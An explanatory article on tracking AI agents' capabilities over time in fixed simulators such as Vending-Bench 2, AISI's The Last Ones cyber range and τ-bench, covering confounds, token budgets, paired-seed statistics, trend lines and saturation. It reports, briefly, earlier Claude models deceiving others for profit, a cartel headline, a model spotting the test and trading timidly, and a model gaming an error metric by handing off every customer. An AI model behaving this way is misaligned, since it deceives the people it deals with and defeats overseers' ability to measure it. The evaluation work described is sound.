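# Tracking AI systems' capabilities and behaviour over time on a fixed common simulator

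## What a fixed simulator holds constant

A fixed simulator is an artificial world whose rules, starting conditions and scoring stay the same for every AI model tested in it. It may simulate a small shop, a company's computer network or a customer-service desk. Researchers give a model a job there, let it act until the simulation ends, and record a score. When a newer model comes out, they give it the same job. Over months or years, this produces a longitudinal series of results in which, ideally, only the model changes.

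In an invented example, a language model runs a simulated bakery for thirty days. Each morning the model receives the sales figures, orders flour and sets the price of bread. Each evening the program calculates how many loaves customers bought. The *world state* is everything that is true in the bakery at one moment, including the cash in the till, the flour in the store room, and facts hidden from the model, such as a two-day delay to tomorrow's flour delivery. A *run* is one complete pass through the thirty days, ending with a final score. Its *trajectory* is the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions at each step. Rain keeps customers away, and the program picks the rainy days with a random number generator that starts from a number called the *seed*, so two runs with the same seed get the same weather.

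A language model only turns text into text, so it needs other software, called the *scaffold*, to run a bakery. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the day's news, stores its notes, gives it tools such as "order flour", and turns its written replies into actions. The model and scaffold together make up an *agent*. Testing an agent tests both at once, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A model reads and writes in chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and the *token budget* caps how many it may use in a run.

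Many tests of language models are simply lists of questions. A model that gets question 7 wrong still meets the same question 8. In the bakery, a model that orders too little flour on Monday has no bread on Wednesday, and it has to make Wednesday's decisions in a poorer shop. In symbols, the simulator applies a rule

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the world state at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's action and *e*ₜ stands for the random events at that step. On a question list the action drops out of the rule, because no answer affects what comes next. In a simulator mistakes can "propagate and compound", as Anthropic puts it, and so can good decisions. It follows that a fixed simulator does not put the same situations in front of every model. It fixes the rule *T* and the opening state, and after a few steps two models are in different worlds, each partly of its own making.

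A live trial has the large advantage of being real, but its conditions change between tests. Suppose the owner of a bakery lets one model run it in March and that model's successor run it in September. The customers, the price of flour and the weather will have changed along with the model, and nobody can recreate the March conditions to test the successor under them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, shared a simulator long before language models could act as agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; formally published in 2013) connected an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console, to a common interface. A program receives the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and is rewarded by the change in the game's score. A reset command restarts the game, and the emulator can save and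 restore its complete state. Independent companies had written the games for human players, so no experimenter could have shaped them to suit a method, and the group tuned its own methods on five games before testing them on fifty others. Hundreds of papers later used the environment, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that they ran it in different ways. For example, some ended a training game when the player lost one life, and others when the whole game was over. Such differences made direct comparison difficult or misleading. The games also contained no randomness, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, the 2017 version added "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the previous move.

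### The seven inputs to a score

The Atari papers shared a simulator and their scores still did not line up, so it helps to write down everything that a score depends on. For a language model in a simulator, seven inputs cover it:

score = *f*(model, scaffold, token budget, simulator version, simulated users, seed, scoring rule)

A longitudinal series is meant to vary only the model and keep the other six fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, gives a similar list in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

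The first input, the model, is strictly one checkpoint as served by one host. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training, and one model name can cover several. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The host, the company that runs the model, can also affect results. Epoch AI describes hosts that cut replies short or return empty ones, which a test may count as the model's failures.

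The scaffold includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and the settings that control how the model samples its words. For the token budget, McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes in a run, including its private reasoning, but not the tokens of any second model that acts as judge. The simulator version is the simulator's code and data, which its makers sometimes revise. Simulated users are the customers, suppliers and other people in the simulator whose words a language model writes. Replacing that language model may make the customers more patient or vaguer, even if the simulator's rules stay the same.

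The seed fixes the program's random draws, such as the rain, but not the model's own variation. *Temperature* sets how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Yet outputs still vary at zero, partly because providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. Simulated users add further variation. The same seven inputs therefore give a range of scores, and testers average over several runs.

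The scoring rule covers how the tester scores each run and combines the results. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98 per cent. For the same agent, a customer-service manager would care about the first figure, while someone looking for a single working solution would care about the second.

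Testers should sometimes let some of the six inputs vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that outputs should always be scored the same way for every model, but that the prompts and settings used to generate them should depend on the question the test is meant to answer. If a prompt suits an old model but confuses a new one, keeping it constant gives a poor picture of what the new model can do. But a tester who fits the scaffold to each model is comparing pairs of model and scaffold, and can no longer claim that only the model changed.

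### Three simulators in use

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It has to search the internet for wholesalers, email them, negotiate and place orders. The goods arrive at a storage address, and the model uses tools to move them into the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model's instructions state that the score is only the bank balance at the end of the year, which excludes unsold stock. Andon Labs publishes the average score of five runs.

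Sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, explain how the original version of the simulator computes them. For each product a language model supplies a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each one per cent change in price. Once a day the program then calculates

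sales = base sales × price factor × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise

and rounds the result, which cannot exceed the stock in the machine. With an elasticity of −2, a price 10 per cent above the reference cuts sales by roughly a fifth. The variety factor rewards a good assortment and takes off up to half for too many options. Every tool the agent uses also moves the clock forward, by between five minutes and five hours. That original version stopped after 2,000 messages and scored net worth, unsold stock included. Its results are in dollars, like those of Vending-Bench 2, but they are not on the same scale.

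The suppliers in this world are not fixed. The model looks for them on the real internet, and in the original version the program also wrote their replies from data it fetched with a search engine. Two models tested a year apart may therefore find different companies selling different things.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a closed computer network for practising attacks. AISI uses it to measure how far a model can carry an attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes 32 steps through a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The score is the number of steps the agent completes, so a run that stalls halfway still yields information. A run may use up to 100 million tokens. The agent learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no signal of partial progress, as McFadyen and colleagues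 explain. The network has no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert.

AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack in its Mythos Preview evaluation, but 14 hours for the same attack in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced the range. The number of steps is therefore a more reliable unit than hours. To track progress over time, the study ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same range and compared them at equal token budgets. Unlike a bank balance, the number of steps has a maximum, so the count can't show further improvement once a model completes them all.

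The third simulator is a customer-service desk, where each run is one short conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent gets a written company policy (the airline does not modify basic economy tickets, for example) and a set of tools, which are its only way to read or change the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

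The conversation can go many ways, but the designers polished each instruction until only one final database was possible under the policy. When the customer ends the conversation, the program makes two checks:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contained the required information, here the two amounts. Otherwise each factor is 0, and the agent fails the task if either is 0. The same tool call on the same records always has the same effect, so differences between two runs of a task come only from the language models playing the agent and the customer.

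### Scores and decisions

A series can record each run's score and the decisions that led to it. The score doesn't always reflect those decisions, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge about their own test, τ-bench. An agent may break the policy by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, but it can still pass because the final database is the same. The opposite happened in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution, and the scoring rule counted the task as failed.

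The other two simulators have the same gap. In The Last Ones, a quiet intrusion and one that would trip every alarm get credit for the same steps. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that pays a fair refund ends the year with less money, other things equal, than one that ignores the customer. Machado and colleagues had already warned that a score is not in itself evidence of progress, because in some Atari games a program can collect small rewards in an endless loop without ever attempting what a human player would consider the point of the game.

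Decisions are harder to record than a bank balance, which is a single number. A year of running the vending machine produces thousands of messages, and somebody has to define what counts as, say, a broken promise to a customer and then find every case. Researchers can do this work later, but only if they keep the trajectories. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to store full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, together with the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. A researcher with these logs can return to a two-year-old run and count the refunds that the model promised but never paid, even if nobody thought to count them at the time.

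## When a difference in scores is a difference between models

Suppose model A finished its thirty days in the bakery with $700 in the till, and model B finishes with $900 six months later. It is natural to conclude that B is better at running a bakery. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Both models ran in the same simulator.
2. Both had the same scaffold and the same token budget.
3. The score means the same for both models.
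4. The gap is larger than chance would produce.

Testers can check the simulator, the scaffold and the budget from records. They have to read trajectories to find out what a score means, and they need repeated runs and some statistics to judge whether a gap between scores could be due to chance.

### Same simulator, same scaffold, same budget

A simulator's makers may edit it between test dates without changing the version number. One safeguard is to have every run record the test setup it used. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, each run starts by writing a fingerprint of the test's files, its timetable of changes and its seed. *ERRAND* compares two runs only if their fingerprints match.

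Sometimes the simulator has to change because the job has changed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery platform that keeps revising its refund and compensation rules. After each revision, a program compiles a new set of simulated customer cases from the latest rules and freezes it. If an agent passes 94 per cent of cases under one set of rules and its successor passes 95 per cent under the next, they have taken different tests, and Jiang and colleagues don't count that as a controlled comparison. In their own evaluation, they ran every version of their model, and every rival, on the same 559 frozen cases.

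The token budget matters because a model that can write more text can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. If a tester doubled the budget between March and September, scores would probably rise even if the model hadn't changed. AISI therefore limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking problems (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It uses the results to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes under the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

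The results understate what models can do. AISI calls its limit of 2.5 million tokens relatively low, and its simple scaffold lowers success rates further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed. AISI expects that scores on its cyber ranges would keep rising if the limit of 100 million tokens were raised, especially for recent models. If newer models gain more from extra tokens, a low cap lowers their scores more than those of older models, and the measured gap between them is probably too small. A capped series tracks what models can do with a small, fixed number of tokens. For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens used, so a reader can compare two models at any point up to the limit.

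Models given equal limits on one resource can still use very different amounts of another. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, had seven language models adjust a simulation of sand under pressure until it matched a laboratory test. All seven had the same agent software, tools and instructions, and each could submit up to 12 simulation jobs in 8 hours. Within these limits, the text in a model's working memory at the end of a session ranged from 45,000 to 403,000 tokens, and the bill ranged from $0.10 to $6.23.

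Scaffolds are harder to hold constant than budgets because engineers keep repairing them. Jiang and colleagues wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which had been answering the platform's customers, with a smaller in-house model. Between July and October 2026 they put six versions of that model into service, and the share of conversations with a confirmed error on the frozen cases fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. Because engineers also fixed defects in the scaffold during those months, Jiang and colleagues say the trend across versions cannot be attributed to the model alone.

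They had a way round this for real customers. GPT-5.4 kept serving part of the traffic throughout, in the same scaffold, so each repair reached both models at once. In customer satisfaction, the first in-house version trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.6 percentage points, the second trailed by 8.0, and the sixth led by 1.7. These differences are much better evidence about the model than the raw trend, but they still assume that a repair helps both models equally. An engineer who rewrote a prompt to fix a problem specific to one model would violate that assumption. The frozen cases lack this protection because GPT-5.4 has only one score on them, so we can't tell how the repairs would have changed it. In a simulator, a tester can get the same protection by rerunning an older model each time the scaffold changes.

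### What counts as the model

A model's name does not reliably identify the system that produced a score. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it found that no model could complete Cooling Tower, the harder of its two cyber ranges. A newer checkpoint under the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI notes that capability can jump without a new release.

Safeguards can also cause identical models to score differently. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Fable is open to the public, and a filter redirects some requests that look like hacking so that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the release, compares the two models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such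 as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks on which the safeguards intervened, although none of those was a hacking task.

So Fable's score measures a combination of a model, a filter and a fallback model, and the fallback can give most of the answers. In one test with simulated attacks on coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99 per cent of those sent to its predecessor, Fable 5, according to paddo. A comparison of the two Fables on that test would therefore mostly compare answers from the same model.

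A series should track whichever of these suits its purpose, and should track the same one throughout. A company choosing a product needs the score of the combination, because that is what it will buy. A researcher who wants to know how fast capabilities are growing needs the score of the weights without the filter, because otherwise a looser filter will look like a more capable model. A tester who logs which model answered each request can see how much of a score came from the fallback.

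### What a score means

Two models can get the same score for very different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods for training their customer-service model on its past mistakes. One method, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to prefer a corrected reply to the faulty one. The resulting model had an error rate of 1.88 per cent, slightly better than the 1.97 per cent of the version they eventually deployed. But it had learned to hand every customer to a human in the first turn, which left it few decisions to get wrong. It passed only 15.1 per cent of the simulated cases, while the deployed version passed 94.1 per cent. To decide which model to promote, the group averages the pass rate and the error-free rate. This combined score was 56.6 for the model that handed off every customer and 96.1 for the deployed one.

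The bank balance in Vending-Bench 2 has a similar weakness, since it depends on both business skill and what a model is willing to do for money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Earlier Claude models had deceived others to increase their profits. Opus 4.8's lower balance could mean that it was worse at trading or that it passed up profitable tricks, and the balance alone doesn't show which. A model's beliefs about its situation can also affect its balance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulator as a test and traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices.

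None of this undermines the claim that B ended the year with more money under these instructions. The stronger claim that B is better at business also requires that both models pursued the money about equally hard and under similar constraints, so the tester needs some evidence of how each model behaved before treating the balance as a measure of skill.

### Noise and shared seeds

Chance affects scores even in a well-controlled comparison. In Han and colleagues' sand experiment, seven models had three sessions each, and 20 of the 21 sessions reached the target. The only failure was by Kimi K3. If all seven models had the same 20-in-21 chance of success in each session, there would still be a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in 21 sessions, so this failure is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than the others.

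For numerical scores, let *σ*A and *σ*B be the standard deviations of the two models' scores, which measure how widely each model's results spread from run to run. Each model completes *n* runs, and the tester matches them in pairs. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

Var = (*σ*A² + *σ*B² − 2*ρσ*A*σ*B) / *n*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the paired scores. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. A common rule of thumb treats a gap as real once it exceeds two standard errors.

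If every run has its own random events, *ρ* is zero. A tester can raise *ρ* by giving both models the same seeds. If a wet month then costs each model $300, the loss cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Simulation researchers call this technique *common random numbers*. The classic analysis, *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992), observes that the first two terms of the variance depend on the systems being compared, while the experimenter can control the last. The idea goes back at least to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall.

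Suppose both standard deviations are $2,000 and each model completes five runs. Without pairing, the variance is (4,000,000 + 4,000,000)/5 = 1,600,000, and the standard error is $1,265. With shared seeds and *ρ* = 0.6, the variance falls to 640,000 and the standard error to $800. For a $1,000 gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be $500, which requires 32 runs per model without pairing and 13 with it.

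Both counts are optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect a real $1,000 gap four times out of five, a tester needs about 65 runs per model without pairing and 26 with it. Very small samples also raise the threshold, because the tester has to estimate the standard deviations from the same runs. With five runs per model, the usual 95 per cent threshold rises from two standard errors to 2.3 without pairing and 2.8 with it. The measured gap must then be at least about $2,900 without pairing, or $2,200 with it.

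In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured *ρ* in an economic simulator where a government learns to set taxes for 100 households, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing makes each run as informative as 1/(1 − *ρ*) independent runs, or 2.5 when *ρ* is 0.6. In one of Sharma's comparisons, a paired analysis of 44 runs showed that the basic income reduced inequality of wealth. When the same runs were treated as independent, the results were also consistent with an increase.

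I don't expect correlations that high between language models. Sharma's seeds fixed all the randomness, including in the learning process, and the two governments differed in only one policy. The seed doesn't control a language model's own variation, so in *ERRAND* repeating a run with the same seed reproduces the world but not the score.

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured how much of the variation in results a seed can control. A small language model worked in a simulated back office with customers, orders and thirteen tools, where a quarter of eligible tool calls could go wrong. For each of 16 tasks, the model made eight attempts under each of eight fixed fault schedules. The schedule explained 33 to 38 per cent of the variance in results before the model was trained on such tasks, and 44 to 53 per cent afterwards. The rest came from the model's sampling and how its choices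 interacted with the faults.

These shares limit *ρ*. If the world's random events explain a fraction *λ*A of one model's variance and *λ*B of the other's, and the models' own sampling is independent, the correlation cannot exceed √(*λ*A*λ*B). Sakib's figures give a limit of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is below the 0.6 used in the worked example. At *ρ* = 0.4, the example needs 20 runs per model. The correlation may be even lower on other simulators, because Sakib chose the mixture of faults so that luck would matter appreciably.

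### Why pairing weakens as runs diverge

Two models run with the same seed may not receive the same events. Suppose the bakery program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, using one for each day's weather and one for each flour delivery. If model A places an extra flour order on day 3, the program uses an extra number, and from day 4 model A's weather no longer matches model B's. Sakib avoids this by tying each random draw to a particular event, such as the second attempt to look up a given order. That attempt then gets the same draw whatever the agent did beforehand.

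The same event can still affect two models differently. A late flour delivery badly hurts a model with an empty store room but hardly affects one with full shelves. As the two shops grow apart over months of simulated trading, fewer events affect both alike, so the correlation drifts towards zero and pairing loses its benefit. Glasserman and Yao advise checking what happens when events change order, since common random numbers work best when the two systems respond similarly to the same input.

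Pairing can also increase the variance of a difference. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found this in a typical inventory model, where shared random numbers produced a negative correlation. The same could happen with a vending machine, which is also an inventory problem. For example, a heatwave could help a model that stocks cold drinks and hurt one that has filled the machine with chocolate.

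Short tasks leave less time for divergence, and they offer another basis for pairing, since both models attempt the same cases. Jiang and colleagues define the difference between two candidates case by case. Their fifth version passed 532 of the 559 cases (95.17 per cent) and their sixth passed 526 (94.10 per cent). Treated as independent samples, these scores differ by less than one standard error. A paired analysis uses only the cases on which the two versions disagree. If the sixth version failed six cases that the fifth had passed and the other results were the same, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. If it failed 26 cases that the fifth had passed and passed 20 that the fifth had failed, the gap is only 0.9. The totals are the same either way, so a tester who wants others to be able to check a comparison should publish the results for each case.

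It is better to use several seeds, and give each of them to both models, than to use one seed for every run. From five runs in a single world, a tester learns a lot about that world and much less about others. If the world's random events explain 40 per cent of the variance, a formula that Sakib gives shows that five runs in one world are equivalent to only 1.9 independent runs for estimating a model's average score.

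The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repeated runs can't remove. AISI estimates it by resampling the existing results 1,000 times, each time drawing tasks and runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the time horizon. The spread of these time horizons gives the error band. The bands are wide for the strongest models, partly because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

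### Two Claude models on one leaderboard

In September 2026 the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 second, at $11,182 ± 2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 third, at $10,937 ± 1,181. Whether the $245 gap reflects a difference between the models depends on the ± figures, which Andon Labs does not define beside the table. They could be standard deviations between runs, standard errors of the average, or the half-widths of 95 per cent confidence intervals.

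The number of runs is also uncertain. The leaderboard gives averages across five runs, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted the same month, shows the same $11,182 for Opus 5 in a chart captioned as six runs per model. The three new models did run six times each, and the caption may have applied that number to the older models too.

The answer for the two Claude models is the same under every interpretation. The table below treats the runs as unpaired and also includes the gap between Opus 5 and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, which is $15,515 ± 1,074.

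| Meaning of ± | Standard error, Opus 5 minus Opus 4.7 | Gap in standard errors | Standard error, Astra minus Opus 5 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, five runs | $1,075 | 0.2 | $1,052 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation, six runs | $981 | 0.2 | $961 | 4.5 |
| 95 per cent interval | $1,227 | 0.2 | $1,201 | 3.6 |
| Standard error | $2,404 | 0.1 | $2,353 | 1.8 |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 cannot be ranked on these results, and running both models on the same seeds would not have changed that. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference between the models' mean scores over five runs would have a standard error of $408 even if their scores were perfectly correlated, because one model's scores vary more than the other's. If the true gap is $245, it would reach two standard errors only after about 385 unpaired runs of each model. Andon Labs reports that a run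 produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, so this would require at least 23 billion output tokens per model.

The meaning of ± does matter for GPT-6 Astra, whose lead over Opus 5 is clear under three of the readings but falls just short of two standard errors under the last.

The same caution applies to apparent declines. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over its six runs, $1,947 less than Opus 5, and Andon Labs noted the drop. If the ± figures are standard deviations and Opus 5.5 varies as much as Opus 5, the drop is about 1.6 standard errors with six runs each. That is worth investigating, but too small to establish that the newer model is worse at running the machine.

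## Capability trends and the point where a simulator saturates

Some gaps between models are too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, finished its simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 with an average of just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and made $8,018. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 then raised the best average to about $11,000, and by late September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

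By then Andon Labs' leaderboard listed 63 models. The straight line the company fits to the record-holders' scores rises by $822 a month. Its R² is 0.95, so it accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in those scores.

Most new models set no record, and their scores are much less orderly than the record scores. On 24 September Andon Labs reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, all below GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1, released by Anthropic the same month, made $5,422, about what Gemini 3 Pro had made ten months earlier. 新智元 reported that its successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth in November. The line shows how the record moved, so it would be a poor guide to what the next model will earn.

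### The Last Ones from 2024 to 2026

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on the cyber range, each with 10 million tokens per run. At this budget, each generation did better than the one before it. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. No run in the study completed the whole attack. The best run, which had a larger token budget, completed 22 steps.

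Two months later Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI gave it 100 million tokens per run, and it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 at the same budget. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the three complete runs.

AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Six successes against three is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The two checkpoints succeeded in nine of their 20 attempts, and if both had the same chance of success, the newer one would get six or more of those nine about 18 per cent of the time.

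When a simulator's steps come in a fixed order, one difficult step hides a model's ability on everything after it. Cooling Tower, AISI's second cyber range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The strongest models of early 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past three. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete the range either, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. The newer checkpoint completed the range three times in ten.

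### How a trend line can mislead

Part of an apparent trend may come from a larger token budget. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so the larger budget alone added about six steps. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, eighteen months of new models had added eight steps. A series that compared GPT-4o at the small budget with Opus 4.6 at the large one would show a rise of 14 steps, about six of them due to the larger budget.

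The study found that performance grows in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so every tenfold increase adds about the same amount:

steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

For Opus 4.6, *b* is about 6, so doubling the budget adds nearly two steps. McFadyen and colleagues found across several tests that newer models usually lead older ones by more when budgets are large. The rate of progress on The Last Ones therefore depends on whether it is measured at 10 million or 100 million tokens. AISI can't trace the rate at 100 million back to 2024 because it ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million.

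Equal gains in steps may not represent equal gains in ability. The same study estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 for the 22 steps completed in the best run. That is an average of about 16 minutes per step for those 22 and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. If human time is a fair guide to difficulty, a model that goes from 22 steps to 32 has advanced more than one that goes from 2 to 12.

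Equal gains in dollars may not reflect equal gains in ability. Andon Labs observes that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at good prices. One model might gain $2,500 because it now keeps using its tools through the autumn, while another gains $2,500 by negotiating lower prices, and the balance alone would not show the difference. Balances for successive Grok models rose from $35 (Grok 4.3) to $3,887, then $9,047, then $10,537. Andon Labs fits a line of $929 a month to the best Grok at each date, but the steps between these versions were $3,852, $5,160 and $1,490, and nobody knows whether the last step was also the smallest gain in ability.

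Testers can partly avoid this by measuring the gap between models in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it matched models that were four months older. A lag in months doesn't depend on whether step 12 is harder than step 11, though it does depend on how fast the leading models were improving at the time.

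A trend line through record-holders is partly fitted to lucky runs, because the record goes to the model with the highest average, and an average of five runs can be high through luck as well as ability. The ± figures of the top ten models on the vending leaderboard average about $1,200. Suppose all 63 models on the leaderboard were equally good. The highest average would still be about $1,300 too high if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, or about $2,900 too high if they are standard errors. The record rose by about $10,000, which is too much for luck to explain, but luck can easily explain which model holds the record at a given moment. A rerun of a record-holder should usually give a somewhat lower score. The slope of the line is less affected than any single point on it, because the early record-holders were probably lucky as well.

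The high R² is less impressive than it looks for a related reason. Each record is by definition higher than the last, and a straight line fits almost any short rising series fairly well. Refitting the trend with each model left out in turn is a more useful check. AISI did this for its time horizons on the narrow cyber suite. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

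These weaknesses matter most for extrapolation. The record nearly tripled in the ten months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. A straight line between those two points and a curve of constant percentage growth differ by about $1,300 at the halfway mark, roughly the size of the ± figures, so the scores barely distinguish them. But from $15,515, another year at $822 a month leads to about $25,000, while another year of the same percentage growth leads to about $54,000.

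Andon Labs itself makes one projection, that its fitted line for Chinese models will cross the Western line in October 2027. The Chinese line rises by $1,047 a month and the Western line by $822, a difference of $225 a month. The Chinese line lags by about 111 days, which is worth about $3,000 at the Western rate and would take 13 months to close. On the leaderboard of the same date, however, GPT-6 Astra was $7,201 ahead of GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model, and closing that gap at $225 a month would take 32 months. The projected date depends mostly on whether the gap is measured from the fitted lines or the latest scores.

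### Saturation and the noisy plateau

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so the trend in steps completed had to end. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls this *stagnation*. The cause may be noise, a test too coarse to register small gains, or a real pause in progress, and a later model may still score clearly higher.

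Scores on Vending-Bench 2 seemed to level off at about $11,000 before the simulator had reached its limit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored too close together to rank, but GPT-6 Astra then made over $4,000 more.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

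The index is near 1 when the top five scores are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well apart. For a test scored as a percentage, each score contributes *s*(1 − *s*)/√*n* to the squared standard error, where *n* is the number of questions. The usual formula divides by *n*, but the group used √*n* so that the few very large tests in its sample would not look precise merely because of their size.

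That choice can change a test's saturation class. If a simulated customer-service desk has 100 tasks, and the best model passes 95 per cent of them and the fifth-best passes 91, the index is 0.88, which the group classes as high saturation. The usual formula gives 0.29, which counts as low. In the group's own sensitivity check, changing this setting hardly altered the order of the tests, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same class. The index is therefore useful for ranking tests, but much less useful for deciding whether one is saturated.

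It also can't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the true ceiling. That ceiling is known for The Last Ones but not for a bank balance. The bank-balance leaderboard of September 2026 showed no sign of saturation, since first and fifth place were more than three standard errors apart even on the least favourable reading of the ± figures.

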